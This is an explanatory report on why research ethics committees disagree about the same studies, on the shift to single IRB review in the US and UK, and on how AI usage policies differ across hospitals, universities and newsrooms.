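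Most multi-site evidence has this flaw. A post published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center calls multi-center trials "gorgeous natural experiments" in how regulators use discretion, but its author knew of no literature that identified the root cause of the variation. This is partly because both the place and the board change from one site to the next.

### Site, board and occasion

For a single protocol, one can write a board's strictness as a sum:

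strictness = average + site + board + occasion

The site part comes from facts about the place, such as state law or the languages patients speak. The board part comes from a committee's lasting habits and values, which it would bring to any site. The occasion part covers whatever would change if the same board met again about the same application, such as who was absent or who spoke first. If the three parts vary independently, their variances also add up:

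total variance = site variance + board variance + occasion variance

Different designs pick up different parts of this total:

| Design | Sources of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Each board reviews its own site | Site, board and occasion |
| Several boards review one site | Board and occasion |
| One board reviews matching applications from several sites | Site and occasion |
| One board reviews one application twice | Occasion |

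Suppose researchers score strictness and find a variance of 10 with the first design, 8 with the second and 3 with the last. The occasion variance is then 3, the board variance is 8 − 3 = 5, and the site variance is 10 − 8 = 2. Local conditions would account for a fifth of the disagreement.

Disagreement that responds to local conditions should show up as differences between sites, although a board can also respond to something irrelevant about a place, such as a hospital's fear of lawsuits. The pluralist arguments that Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin made in 2004 could justify some of the disagreement that comes from the boards themselves, if it reflects values that members have thought about. The occasion of a review, like the order of an agenda, doesn't seem to justify any disagreement.

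The assumption of independence is doubtful, because local circumstances influence boards. In *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, several boards appeared more cautious because their institutions had experienced federal audits or shutdowns, or because they feared them. Such a history is a local condition, but it provides little evidence of what patients there need today.

### Three committees in one English region

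*Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making* (Angell, Sutton and colleagues, 2006) is the best-known attempt to compare committees in the same area. Over a year, the three research ethics committees covering Leicestershire, Northamptonshire and Rutland each reviewed the same 18 applications. One committee led the review of each application, and the applicant received only that committee's decision. The other two reviewed it as an unlabelled "dummy" among their ordinary business, though members may sometimes have guessed which applications were dummies.

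All three committees reached the same decision on 11 applications and differed on seven. On one study, the first committee refused approval, the second declared the study outside its remit, and the third gave a "provisional" decision, meaning it asked for changes or more information.

Since most decisions were provisional, the committees would often have agreed by luck. Kappa corrects for this, and the published table contains everything needed to work it out:

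1. Angell and colleagues counted the one favourable decision as provisional. Of the 54 decisions, 43 were then provisional or favourable, nine were unfavourable and two were "outside remit".
2. Three committees make three pairs per application, so there are also 54 pairs of decisions. Twelve applications now show full agreement, which gives 36 matching pairs. Five more applications split two to one and give one matching pair each. Observed agreement is 41/54 = 0.759.
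3. Two decisions drawn at random in these proportions would match with probability (43/54)² + (9/54)² + (2/54)² = 0.663.
4. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement: (0.759 − 0.663) / (1 − 0.663) = 0.285.

The published kappa for agreement between the committees is 0.286, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Angell and colleagues call this "slight".

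The kappa value deserves very little weight because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.73. The true level of agreement might be no better than chance, or it might be fairly good. Kappa can also change sharply with a single decision when one answer dominates. All three committees refused one of the applications. If one committee had given a provisional decision instead, kappa would have dropped to 0.11.

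We also can't tell from the table whether some committees are consistently stricter than others or whether their decisions vary from one occasion to the next. The third committee refused five applications and the others refused two each, but randomly shuffling the three decisions within each application gives some committee at least five refusals about 23 percent of the time. To learn more, the researchers would have had to send a committee the same application twice.

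The committees served the same region and read the same applications about the same patients, but they split on more than a third of the applications. Local conditions can therefore explain little of their disagreement.

### What the committees objected to

If local conditions drove committees' decisions, their letters to researchers should mention those conditions. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) analyzes the 54 letters that the three committees wrote about the 18 applications. Problems with informed consent came up most often, followed by scientific design and the care of participants. Considerations about the community came up least often. The committees also differed in the problems they identified and the changes they wanted researchers to make.

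A committee might consider the community carefully, find no problems, and so not mention it in its letter. These 18 studies may also have raised few questions about the community. Still, if committees rarely object on behalf of the community, differences between communities probably don't explain their disagreements.

Interviews in the United States support the same conclusion. For *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 board chairs, administrators and members. They favored local review and often defended it by appealing to community values, but none gave a clear example of those values differing between communities. The closest example came from a rural chair who found patients harder to recruit there than in the city, but who attributed this to unfamiliarity with research and three-hour drives. Interviewees attributed differences between boards mainly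 to institutional history and the personalities of chairs and outspoken members. The lack of a clear example is fairly strong evidence, because people defending local review had good reason to offer one.

Local boards sometimes know facts that can improve a study. One board reviewed a study meant to teach young mothers how to comfort their babies. Nothing in the protocol looked wrong, but the board knew that the chosen hospital took only private patients, while the mothers who stood to gain most were poor and went to public clinics. It urged the researchers to advertise in those clinics too. A distant board could have acted on this fact just as well, but only if it had known to ask about it.

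### Fifteen and twenty committees on one application

England's Health Research Authority, which coordinates 67 ethics committees, holds exercises in which many committees review the same real application, one that has already gone through ethics review. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyzes the minutes from two of these exercises.

In the first, 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Nine gave provisional decisions and six refused. In the second, 20 committees considered a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborn babies who share their parents' bed. Fifteen gave provisional decisions and five refused. The committees that refused the sleep box study cited safety or the inclusion of vulnerable mothers. For the herbal trial, it is unclear from the minutes why some committees refused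 when others with similar discussions asked for changes.

To measure whether committees noticed the same problems, Trace and Kolstoe also sorted the comments into themes. They called a theme a "top theme" if more than half of the committees raised it. A committee's consistency score is the share of the themes it raised that were top themes.

The average score was 0.23 for the herbal trial, 0.35 for the sleep boxes, and 0.32 for a third study, a trial of blood transfusions for premature babies. So roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the points a typical committee raised were ones that most of the others did not raise. Many were minor. In the herbal trial, 37 of the 130 themes concerned updates or clarifications to the participant information sheet.

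A committee's score falls when it raises concerns outside the top themes. In the herbal exercise, one committee raised nine themes, four of them top themes, and scored 0.44. Another raised 35 themes, five of them top themes, and scored 0.14. The second committee caught more of the shared concerns but scored much lower because it also listed 30 other themes. A committee that was alone in spotting a real danger would lower its score by mentioning it. The averages show that committees raise different concerns, but they are a poor guide to which committees protect people well.

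The exercises probably exaggerate disagreement over decisions. The committees knew they were taking part in an exercise, which seems to have made some unusually thorough and others unusually brief. They also couldn't question the researchers, whose answers might have turned some refusals into approvals.

### Reviewers with no local patients

Disagreement also occurs where local patients can't be the cause. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees each review the same tenth of its submitted papers, with reviewers split between them at random. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35 percent. These rates give a kappa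 of about 0.34, close to the English committees' figure.

The committees agreed less on ethics. One set flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. (Random flagging would have put less than one paper on both, on average.) Beygelzimer and colleagues blame uncertainty about which papers reviewers should flag. On 24 papers, each committee was also unanimous but the two reached opposite conclusions, so one board's unanimity does not prove that another board would agree.

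A conference is an imperfect model for an ethics board because it has to reject about three-quarters of its submissions, and many are borderline. The committees that approve animal research in the United States are a closer match. In *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) randomly sampled 50 of these committees, collected three recent protocols from each, and had another committee in the sample review each protocol again. The two sets of approval decisions were statistically unrelated.

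This comes close to separating the effect of the board from the effect of local conditions, because an outside committee judged the same laboratory's work. But the outsiders also knew less about the laboratory. *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a 2001 report in the journal Animal Welfare, mentions that second reviews tended to be harsher. One reason might be that a committee trusts a protocol less when it has never met the researcher. But the harshness did not fully account for the disagreement.

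Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, reports that the committees disagreed significantly about every aspect of the protocols except the animals' expected pain, which was also the only aspect with detailed criteria. That supports precise rules, though it may also be easier to agree about pain than about whether research is worthwhile. In an earlier American study that Varga reviews, 32 committees judged four invented protocols. They generally agreed that researchers should refine the protocols to reduce pain, but agreed less about how to assess whether the use of animals was justified.

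### Three refusals over opt-out consent

*Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) describes a blinded test of 12 committees, based on a proposed trial in premature babies. Some hospitals stop milk feeds while a premature baby has a blood transfusion, and others continue them. Nobody knew which practice was safer, so the researchers planned to assign babies to one or the other at random. Staff would explain the trial to parents and enroll the baby unless the parents objected, an arrangement known as opt-out consent.

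Nine of the 12 committees approved the trial. The other three refused because they considered its opt-out consent invalid. One called it "recruitment without consent". Another thought parents should be asked for consent because there was time to ask them. The third accepted that opt-out consent can be justified, but not in this trial. None of the committees objected to the trial's use of electronic patient records.

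Three committees independently rejected the same feature, treating parents' silence as consent. Two held to their view after reading the researchers' defense of it, and the third refused without any correspondence. If these refusals were due to chance, we would expect the reasons to vary more. Reasonable people disagree about whether silence counts as consent, particularly when the parents have just had a premature baby. This looks like a principled disagreement that comes mostly from differences between boards.

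Some of the disagreement may still be due to chance. One committee first wrote that the opt-out option "does not seem to be ethical" but approved it after seeing more evidence, so different correspondence might have changed another decision too. The sample was also self-selected, since only 27 of the 88 committees the Health Research Authority approached agreed to take part.

Even when committees disagree on principle, what happens to families can still depend on luck. A British multi-site trial needs approval from only one committee, so by these figures the researchers had about a one in four chance of getting one that would refuse. Gale and colleagues advise researchers who meet an unjustified refusal to resubmit to another committee with a detailed defense. If two of these 12 committees were picked at random, the chance that both would refuse is 3/12 × 2/11, or about 1 in 22. *The WHEAT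 pilot trial*, the protocol for the trial that followed, uses opt-out consent.

### What each side can claim

One rough test is to compare studies in which committees reviewed a single application with studies in which each committee reviewed its own site. If local conditions mattered a great deal, committees reviewing their own sites should disagree more. The European sepsis study supplies three national examples of the second kind. The last column gives the chance that two reviews, picked at random, differ on whether to refuse:

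| Study | What committees reviewed | Not refused | Refused | Two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine, England | One application | 9 | 6 | 51% |
| Sleep boxes, England | One application | 15 | 5 | 39% |
| Transfusion trial, UK | One application | 9 | 3 | 41% |
| Sepsis, Germany | Their own sites | 12 | 3 | 34% |
| Sepsis, Italy | Their own sites | 14 | 8 | 48% |
| Sepsis, Israel | Their own sites | 5 | 4 | 56% |

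The two groups look much the same. The comparison is only suggestive, because the protocols differ in how contentious they are, the sepsis figures count hospital units without approval, and the first two English exercises count opinions that researchers had no chance to change. But there is no sign here that differences between places add much to the disagreement that committees produce anyway.

People who favor common rules can therefore claim that much disagreement has nothing to do with patients' circumstances, but not that common rules would remove it. Like the American boards, the English committees disagreed despite shared guidance, even after the Health Research Authority had given them a standard template with ten areas to consider. A useful rule would have to state, for example, when opt-out consent is acceptable. Gale and colleagues saw a need for guidance on that question, but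 suggested that deciding case by case might work better than rigid instructions from above.

Defenders of local judgment can point out that none of the single-application studies varied the place, so none can show that place is unimportant. They can also cite the transfusion trial as a real case of pluralism. Their weakest claim is that boards differ because their populations do. This may be true of some studies, particularly those involving tribes, but the evidence so far gives little reason to believe it for ordinary hospitals.

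### A crossed experiment

To settle the matter, researchers would need to have each board review other boards' sites as well as its own. In the chatbot study from the first section, the boards at Eastgate and St Brendan's would each review a series of proposals for both hospitals. The table shows how often each board might require a nurse to check the answers, under three explanations:

| Explanation | Eastgate's board, Eastgate | Eastgate's board, St Brendan's | St Brendan's board, Eastgate | St Brendan's board, St Brendan's |
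|---|---|---|---|---|
| The places differ | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| The boards differ | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Only the local board knows the place | 60% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

An ordinary multi-site study fills in only the first and last of these columns of figures, where all three explanations predict the same result. Their predictions differ in the middle columns.

Only the third pattern would clearly favor local boards. Under the first, any board that knew the facts would reach the same decision, so a central board could do the job if hospitals sent it the right information. *Local context review by single institutional review boards* lists the kinds of information that might matter, including characteristics of the participants, research team and institution. Researchers could vary these one at a time. To test for the third pattern, they would also need to use real hospitals and leave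 some facts about them out of the applications, because a board can't show what it knows about a place if every board has been given the same facts.

To separate the remaining parts of the disagreement, researchers could send some applications back to the same board a year later, with the names changed, and measure how much its decisions vary from one occasion to another. They could also recruit several boards from each area. If neighboring boards made more similar decisions than distant ones did, even when reviewing the same site, that would be evidence that local values shape decisions.

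The experiment would be large because, as in the test of consent forms, it would take about 350 decisions of each kind to reliably detect a gap of ten percentage points, here between requiring a nurse 30 percent of the time and 40 percent. If the comparison is between two types of hospital, 30 boards could make these decisions by reviewing 24 applications each, 12 for each type. That is a lot to ask of volunteers. Angell and colleagues had to stop at 18 applications, partly because of the burden on three committees.

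AI policies would be easier to test, because a proposal can fit on a page. Researchers could describe the same chatbot to many hospitals' AI committees, vary the number of night nurses or the share of patients with kidney disease, and ask which protections each committee would require.

In a similar test of written rules, *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (Poudyal, 2026) applied the same 15 cases of students using AI to the published policies of 20 Australian universities. It classified each of the 300 combinations on a scale from clearly permitted to clearly prohibited, with a separate category for cases the documents could not settle. The results were the same for all the universities when an assignment expressly banned AI. They diverged most when a student openly used AI to rewrite language or to draft a paragraph. The student's conduct was the same everywhere, so it can't explain the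 divergence.

Some apparent differences between universities may be differences in how someone read an unclear rule. A second person classified 75 of the combinations without seeing the first set of answers and agreed on 57 percent, with a kappa of 0.395. The staff who apply a written policy also change from one meeting to the next, even when the policy stays the same. A fuller test would give the same case to several lecturers at each university. If two lecturers at one university disagreed as often as lecturers at different universities, differences between the policies could not be the main reason that students receive different treatment.

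## What centralizing ethics review has changed

Under single IRB review, one board rules for every hospital in a study, so two hospitals can't get opposite rulings. In the ventilator trial, this would have prevented one hospital from enrolling patients without consent while the other 15 had to ask for it. The board could still have made a poor decision, and the 16 hospitals could still have differed in how carefully they carried it out.

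### How one board reviews for many hospitals

Suppose the federal government pays for a trial of the chatbot at 20 hospitals, and Eastgate leads it. Under the Common Rule, the funding agency can choose the board, or Eastgate can propose one for the agency to accept. Eastgate might offer its own board, but reviewing for other hospitals is a lot of work. According to HHS's summary of a September 2020 workshop, Ann Johnson, who directed the University of Utah's board, said that to review for outsiders the university needed more staff and members, liability protection, a way to estimate the cost of each review, and computer systems that other institutions could use. Utah's board accepts only the studies that suit it.

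The other 19 hospitals then each sign a reliance agreement accepting the chosen board's review. If every hospital negotiated its own terms, the contracts could take longer than the reviews they replaced. Dove calls the time and effort these negotiations take the main operational concern about single review. Hospitals can avoid some of this negotiation by joining SMART IRB, a national platform with a standard agreement.

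Next, the board has to learn about 19 hospitals that its members may never have seen. It can send each one a local context form with questions about state law, patients' languages and staffing, but the form is useful only if it includes the right questions. When the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center prepared to review for other institutions in 2020, its working group had to figure out what those institutions would need it to consider. A form for the chatbot trial would probably include a question about whether a nurse is on duty at night, but might omit one about whether patients share a phone with relatives who could read the answers.

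Even after the board approves the study, each institution remains responsible for safeguarding the rights and welfare of the people in it, according to eCFR's *Cooperative Research*. St Brendan's would have to make sure its nurses knew the protocol and followed it. It could refuse to join the trial but could not rewrite the protocol for its own patients.

Suppose the chatbot at St Brendan's then tells a patient to take ibuprofen, and her kidneys fail. The board may have approved a dangerous plan, or the hospital may have departed from a safe one. A good reliance agreement specifies in advance who investigates, who reports to the government and who keeps the records, but it can't determine who was at fault for the injury. Johnson told the workshop that worries about liability deter many institutions from serving as the single board.

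Single review has a clear advantage after an injury. One board can hear about problems at all 20 hospitals and stop the trial everywhere. Most of the Indian committee members surveyed in 2026, by contrast, had no contact with the committees at a trial's other sites. The single board also has sole responsibility and the power to insist on changes, both of which Menikoff thought many boards lacked.

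### From local review to a national requirement

American ethics review was local by design. In 1967 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, argued that local groups would have "a much closer rapport with their communities" and better understand what privacy meant to the people there. The commission that wrote the Belmont Report also preferred local committees to regional or national ones. Federal rules later let institutions share a review, but Dove notes that institutions rarely did, because they feared liability or valued their own review.

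Cancer research was an early exception. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), a federal agency that funds cancer trials, set up a central board because repeated reviews were limiting patients' chances to join trials. HHS dates the launch to 2004. By 2020 the program covered 2,700 institutions, 22,000 investigators and 650 protocols. If each protocol had run at only 20 institutions, local boards would have had to do 13,000 initial reviews without the central board.

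The United Kingdom centralized more completely. A 2001 European directive required each member state to give a single ethics opinion on each multi-site drug trial within its borders. When Britain put the directive into law in 2004, it extended the policy to all multi-site research that its health service committees review. Since then, one committee's opinion has been valid across the country. This was easier than it would have been in the United States, because the British committees are government-run public bodies and don't belong to particular hospitals.

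In June 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced that it would expect review by a single ethics board for most multi-site studies it funds in the United States. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *NIH Policy Single IRB*, the aim was to speed up research "without compromising ethical principles". The policy took effect in January 2018, and the revised Common Rule extended the requirement to other federally funded research in January 2020. The Department of Health and Human Services had received more than 300 comments on the proposed extension, with more opposed than in favor.

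A tribe whose law requires more than one review can still review a study that the single board has approved, because the requirement makes an exception for such laws. The requirement also doesn't cover research sites outside the United States. HHS explained that an American board might find it hard to judge local conditions there.

### Where the FDA's proposal stands

Many drug company trials receive no federal money, so the Common Rule doesn't apply to them. In September 2022 the FDA proposed to close this gap with *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research*, a rule that would require single review for the multi-site research it regulates within the United States. WCG's *FDA's Proposed Rule for Single IRB Review in Cooperative Research* (2025) lists four exceptions, including one for highly specialized products that need local expertise.

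The proposal had still not become a requirement in late 2026. The government had expected to publish the final rule in January 2026, according to WCG's *Demystifying FDA Processes*. But CustomsMobile's *Cooperative research*, a copy of the regulation checked on February 10, still has the old wording, under which institutions "may use joint review". In June, HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to speed up clinical trials, described the FDA as "considering rulemaking" on the subject. Formal rulemaking can take more than a year, according to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026).

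In August, the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the FDA's work, listed "Single IRB Rule" under "Final Actions and Guidance Documents" in *The Foundation's Role in Advancing Medical Product Development in the United States* (2026). The heading probably refers to a planned final rule rather than one already issued, because the foundation's *Detailed Crosswalk* (2026) places the same item in the 2026 Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned regulations. In December, CTTI's *New State Of Brief Explores the Future of IRB Review* (2026), from a group that works to improve clinical trials, still called the change a "potential expansion".

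For now, a company without federal funding may have to put one protocol through a separate review at each of its sites. Much would remain unsettled even if the FDA finished the rule. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access Payment* (2026) mentions open questions about how to select the board, how to review state law and other local issues, and how to divide duties between the board and the hospitals. APLU, an association of public universities, reports in its *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) that HHS is planning a separate proposal on exemptions and board oversight.

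### Is single review faster?

Whether a single ethics board shortens the wait for approval depends partly on the hospital. Suppose three hospitals' own boards would take 30, 60 and 120 days to approve a study. A single board takes 60 days, and each hospital then needs another 30 days for its reliance agreement and local context form, so all three can start on day 90. The slowest hospital starts 30 days sooner, but the fastest starts 60 days later, and the average wait rises from 70 days to 90. If the hospitals had signed a standing agreement beforehand and filled in their forms during the review, all three could have started on day 60.

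Review is also only one cause of delay. HHS estimates that board approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can add up to 13 months before an American drug trial enrolls its first patient. It identifies budgets and contracts as key barriers to opening a trial, and agreeing on a budget alone can take several months. Single review does not change those negotiations. It also does not speed up a trial at one hospital whose board waits for the FDA's go-ahead before reviewing the protocol.

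### Who pays for it?

Centralizing review saves staff time only if the hospitals stop doing most of the work that the single board now does. In the study of 43 veterans' clinics, local review took about 4,680 hours of staff time, or about 109 hours per clinic. If a single review had taken 500 hours, and each clinic had still spent 40 hours on its agreement, its form and its own checks, the total would have been 500 + (43 × 40) = 2,220 hours, less than half as much.

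With these invented numbers, single review saves time in any study with at least eight sites. In a smaller study, the 500 hours of central work exceed the total saved at 69 hours per site. A clinic that repeats the full review saves no time, but the study as a whole still would unless 36 or more of the 43 clinics did the same. If they all did, the total would rise to 5,180 hours, more than with no central board.

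Centralizing review also moves its cost from one budget to another. A hospital that reviews its own studies can absorb the expense in its general overheads, where researchers may never notice it, but a board that reviews for 20 hospitals needs to charge someone. Texas Southwestern set up a system to produce price quotes for researchers' grant applications. Joshua Fedewa, who described the system at the HHS workshop, added that becoming a single board affects the institution's research teams at least as much as its review office.

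### Where disagreement survives

Single review replaces some inconsistency between hospitals with inconsistency between studies. If two similar trials in premature babies at Eastgate each had a different single board, one board might accept opt-out consent and the other reject it. British committees disagreed in this way when they reviewed the transfusion trial. One study might then enroll a baby unless the parents objected, while the other waited for parents in the next room to agree. Under local review, Eastgate's own board would have reviewed both trials and could at least have noticed the difference.

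A central board can try to make its own decisions more consistent. NCI's program has a tool that sorts the changes its board demands by whether they rest on the regulatory criteria for approval. If a member wanted to strike the word "hope" from a brochure, the tool would record whether the objection rested on a criterion. Members can also attend workshops on how to write such demands, and the board publishes its minutes. These methods could work for a local board too, but few hospitals review enough studies to justify building them.

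Hospitals can also repeat the review. A hospital can decline to join a study even though it can't replace the single board's decision, so it has a reason to go through the protocol again before it signs. Hospitals may also repeat the review out of habit. In the German and Austrian studies, which had no single-review rule, only four boards simply accepted the first board's favorable decision. Dove, who supports the American requirement, concedes that it does not completely end multiple review.

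Consent forms can also become inconsistent again. Fedewa recommended master templates, but a template usually needs blank sections for details that respond to local needs, such as a telephone number or a paragraph required by state law. If hospitals also use these sections to restore warnings they prefer, patients in the same trial may again read different accounts of its risks. The single board can prevent this by requiring its approval for every local change, but it would then have to do some of the work that reliance was meant to save.

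### Are participants better protected?

In *Operation TrialBlazer*, HHS asserts that duplicate reviews create an administrative burden "without any corresponding benefit to research participants". HHS was more careful when it revised the Common Rule, saying that little evidence suggested this effort had significantly increased participants' well-being and acknowledging that data on boards' effectiveness was generally unavailable.

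If nobody has measured whether local review protects people, we can conclude very little from the lack of evidence that it does. The 2011 review of 43 studies found none that measured protection. Linda Parreco, who presented NCI's experience at the 2020 workshop, observed that people don't always know how to define or measure the quality of a review.

The government therefore adopted single review without a baseline for comparison. In January 2020, CTTI, which had produced *Recommendations for Using Single IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials*, was presenting a framework that could help evaluate the NIH policy. That policy had taken effect two years earlier, and the Common Rule's requirement took effect that same month. The framework would have been more useful in 2017, while researchers could still record what happened to participants under the old system.

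Dove and colleagues once described the choice between single and local review as a state of "policy equipoise", meaning that nobody had yet shown either to be superior. That seems right about protection. The efficiency case for single review is much stronger, at least for large studies, and it may be enough for many purposes. If one review protects people as well as 20, there is no good reason to pay for 20. But the efficiency case doesn't show that centralizing made anyone safer.

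Dove describes an international movement to give promoting research the same weight as protecting participants. Dove supports it, but warns that regulators could tilt too far toward promotion, and asks how we would know if they had. That question is pressing for the reforms in *Operation TrialBlazer*, which HHS presents largely as a response to competition from China and Australia. Anyone can see whether American trials start sooner, but a slight increase in the danger to participants could easily go unnoticed.

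### A few large boards

Stephen Rosenfeld, introducing a session he moderated at the HHS workshop, warned that the requirement could leave a few boards responsible for a large share of federally funded research. Fixed costs favor large boards, because a board has to pay for lawyers, accountants and computer systems whether it reviews five outside studies or 500, and a large one can spread the expense over more fees. WCG, a large commercial reviewer that stands to gain from this, predicts that many institutions unwilling or unable to serve as single boards will have to rely on others.

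University boards offer an alternative to commercial ones. Utah decided that its board had to cover its costs but didn't need to make a profit, and could refuse studies it wasn't equipped to judge. Johnson told the workshop that "efficiency is not an ethical principle". But a board this selective won't take much business from a company that reviews nearly everything.

The FDA's proposal strengthens the worry about reviewer shopping. In federally funded research, the funding agency must approve the choice of board. In industry research, WCG expects the sponsor to choose the board and hospitals to accept that choice or stay out of the study. A company that found one lenient board would then need no other board's approval. When GAO tested three boards with its invented surgical product, the two skeptical ones could have protected patients at their own sites. Under the proposed rule, a sponsor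 could choose the third board, and those patients would be protected only if their hospitals stayed out of the study.

CareQ's 2025 slides, *FDA sIRB Mandate*, raise the related concern that poor review processes will spread across more studies. This is the shared-error argument again, and competition between boards doesn't fully answer it. If nobody measures how well boards protect people, hospitals can't easily compare them, so boards are likely to compete on what customers can observe, mainly price and speed.

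### Do single boards miss what local boards know?

Dove considers the appeal to local context "a red herring". The argument is easiest to assess as a list of what has to be true before a study needs a local board:

1. Something about the place is relevant to the study.
2. The local board knows about it.
3. The local board knows about it better than another board would.
4. It gives the board a reason to change the study or its judgment of it.
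5. The single board could not have found it out.

Brian Gladue, an administrator of research protections in Texas, defended local review by writing that "all ethical reviews are local", because each board learns what works in its own area. Dove replies that nobody has produced evidence that boards have this special rapport with their communities, or that it improves reviews. Scientific reviewers routinely assess studies from the funder's location. A university's board and the medical center's board across town shouldn't disagree about whether informed consent matters.

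Klitzman's interviews with American board members and staff contain evidence for both sides. As Dove would predict, nobody gave a clear example of values differing between communities. But one local board knew that the hospital chosen for the study of young mothers took only private patients. That case satisfies the first four conditions, and it fails the fifth only if a single board would have thought to ask who uses the hospital.

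A form is good at collecting facts that its author expected to matter, such as the age at which people can consent under state law. Local members can notice something that nobody expected. The main question seems to be how often they do so and how often it matters. The interviews can't show this, but the crossed experiment could.

Dove observed five British health service committees during 2016 and found them remarkably alike. They followed the same agenda, and typically a lead reviewer spoke for seven to 15 minutes, a second reviewer added a few points, and the chair then invited comments from the others. The members knew little about how other committees worked, so they hadn't simply copied one another. Dove attributes the similarity to the national authority that manages the committees.

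This is good evidence that committees in different places can work in the same way. It is much weaker evidence that they would reach the same decisions, because Dove watched ordinary meetings and did not give all five committees the same application. When the Health Research Authority gave other committees the same application, they disagreed about whether to refuse it.

Dove also doubts that the United States has the strong central oversight and broad support that made the British system work. The country has thousands of public and private boards, and HHS inspects only a few each year. A single opinion from one of those boards is therefore less reassuring than one from a committee that a national authority trains and supervises.

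On the whole, Dove's argument is the stronger one for ordinary hospital trials. A board might learn that one hospital takes only private patients by telephoning someone who works there, which would take far less work than twenty full reviews. But the skeptics are right that someone has to make the call. The law already allows for a board's lack of local knowledge in the obvious cases, by exempting foreign sites and respecting tribal law, but a board can also be unfamiliar with a hospital in its own country.

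### What a central body for AI rules would remove

Suppose one body set AI rules for both Eastgate and St Brendan's, and tested the chatbot on behalf of both. It would remove some causes of unequal protection and leave others untouched:

| Cause of the difference | Would a central body remove it? |
|---|---|
| The hospitals interpret "clinical message" differently | Yes, if the body interprets it for both |
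| Only one hospital tests the model on kidney questions | Yes, if both use the same version |
| St Brendan's has no nurse at night | No, though the body could require a safe alternative |
| One hospital's nurse only skims the drafts | No |
| Eastgate adds a protection of its own | No, unless the body forbids additions |
| Two central bodies approve rival chatbots by different standards | No |

Experience with centralized ethics review suggests that the arrangements around the central body matter as much as its rules. If vendors chose the body, they might prefer a lenient one. Hospitals would need a standard agreement on whether the vendor, the central body or the hospital must act when the chatbot gives dangerous advice. They would also need a way to report local facts that the body had not asked about, such as that most patients at a clinic use the chatbot through an interpreter.

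The body would also need a way to make hospitals comply. Single review spread in American research because the government could make it a condition of research funding, and industry trials remain outside the requirement because they don't rely on that funding. A rule tied to federal AI grants would miss most hospitals that buy a chatbot. Their committees would keep making their own decisions, perhaps about the same product.

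AI regulators could at least avoid the missing baseline by measuring safety before they centralize review. If a central body were due to take over review at 100 hospitals, it could choose 50 at random to start in the first year and leave the others until the second. Researchers could put the same invented patient questions to all 100 chatbots before the change and again a year later, and count how many dangerous answers reached the patient. They could also record how long approvals took and what they cost. If approvals became faster in the first 50 hospitals but dangerous answers became more common, the regulator would find out while the other 50 still had their old committees.

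## How AI rules differ between hospitals, universities and other institutions

It would help to know how much existing AI rules differ before a government puts one body in charge of them. Researchers have begun to measure these differences at universities, newsrooms and hospitals, mostly by reading published policies or asking managers what their institutions do.

### University-wide and school policies

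Manikonda and Outlaw (2026), in *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?*, used software to analyze the AI policies of 130 American research universities in 34 states. The university-wide policies focused on data security, buying software and managing risk. Policies from individual business schools dealt more with teaching and which tools students could use.

The evidence about schools is thin because only eight business schools had their own policy. All eight are prestigious, among them Harvard Business School and Wharton. Policies with different emphases may also protect students equally well. A Wharton student has to follow both the university's rules on data and the school's rules on coursework, so the two documents may just cover different topics. The student would have a problem if the rules conflicted, for example if the school recommended a chatbot that the university hadn't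 cleared for confidential data.

The firmness of the wording probably matters more. Manikonda and Outlaw counted strong words such as "must" and weak ones such as "may", and found that weak words outnumbered strong ones in 95 percent of the university policies. The count can mislead, since "students may not upload medical records" contains a weak word but states a strict rule. But several universities call their documents "guidelines", and Manikonda and Outlaw could not tell whether these were mandatory. If lecturers can't tell either, two of them could read the same document and treat their students differently.

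### What people may tell a chatbot

*Analyzing Security and Privacy Challenges in Generative AI Usage Guidelines* (Ng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) covers 46 documents from 43 universities in 12 countries, collected between June and December 2024. Two researchers coded 22 of the guidelines separately, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.65, much higher than the 0.395 in the Australian comparison of university policies. The sample is skewed toward highly ranked universities that publish in English.

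The universities broadly agree that people should keep sensitive data out of AI tools, but they define sensitive data differently. Caltech gives examples, such as unpublished research data. Harvard bars anything at "Level 2 and above" on its own confidentiality scale. McGill prohibited using any generative AI tool for university purposes unless the university had formally approved it. A professor who moved from Caltech to McGill would have to learn a new rule, but students' records might be equally safe at both.

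The University of California, Berkeley, let people enter "medium sensitivity" information into Google's Gemini but only "low sensitivity" information into Microsoft's Copilot. Ng and colleagues suggest that the university may have agreed to different terms with the two companies. If Google had promised to protect the data better, that would justify the different rules.

Differences in what universities provide are harder to justify, because students need privacy just as much at a university that can't afford to license a private AI tool. The University of Michigan offered students a free private chatbot, and ETH Zurich offered a version of Copilot that does not use their personal data for training. Elsewhere, students often had to choose a safe product themselves, though many guidelines evaluated few products in detail.

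### Where newsrooms and universities agree

*Local Differences, Global Lessons* (Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers, 2025) compares rule by rule the AI policies of ten European news organizations and ten European universities. The researchers checked 27 universities to find ten with public guidelines, so the comparison leaves out 17 whose students had no published rules to rely on.

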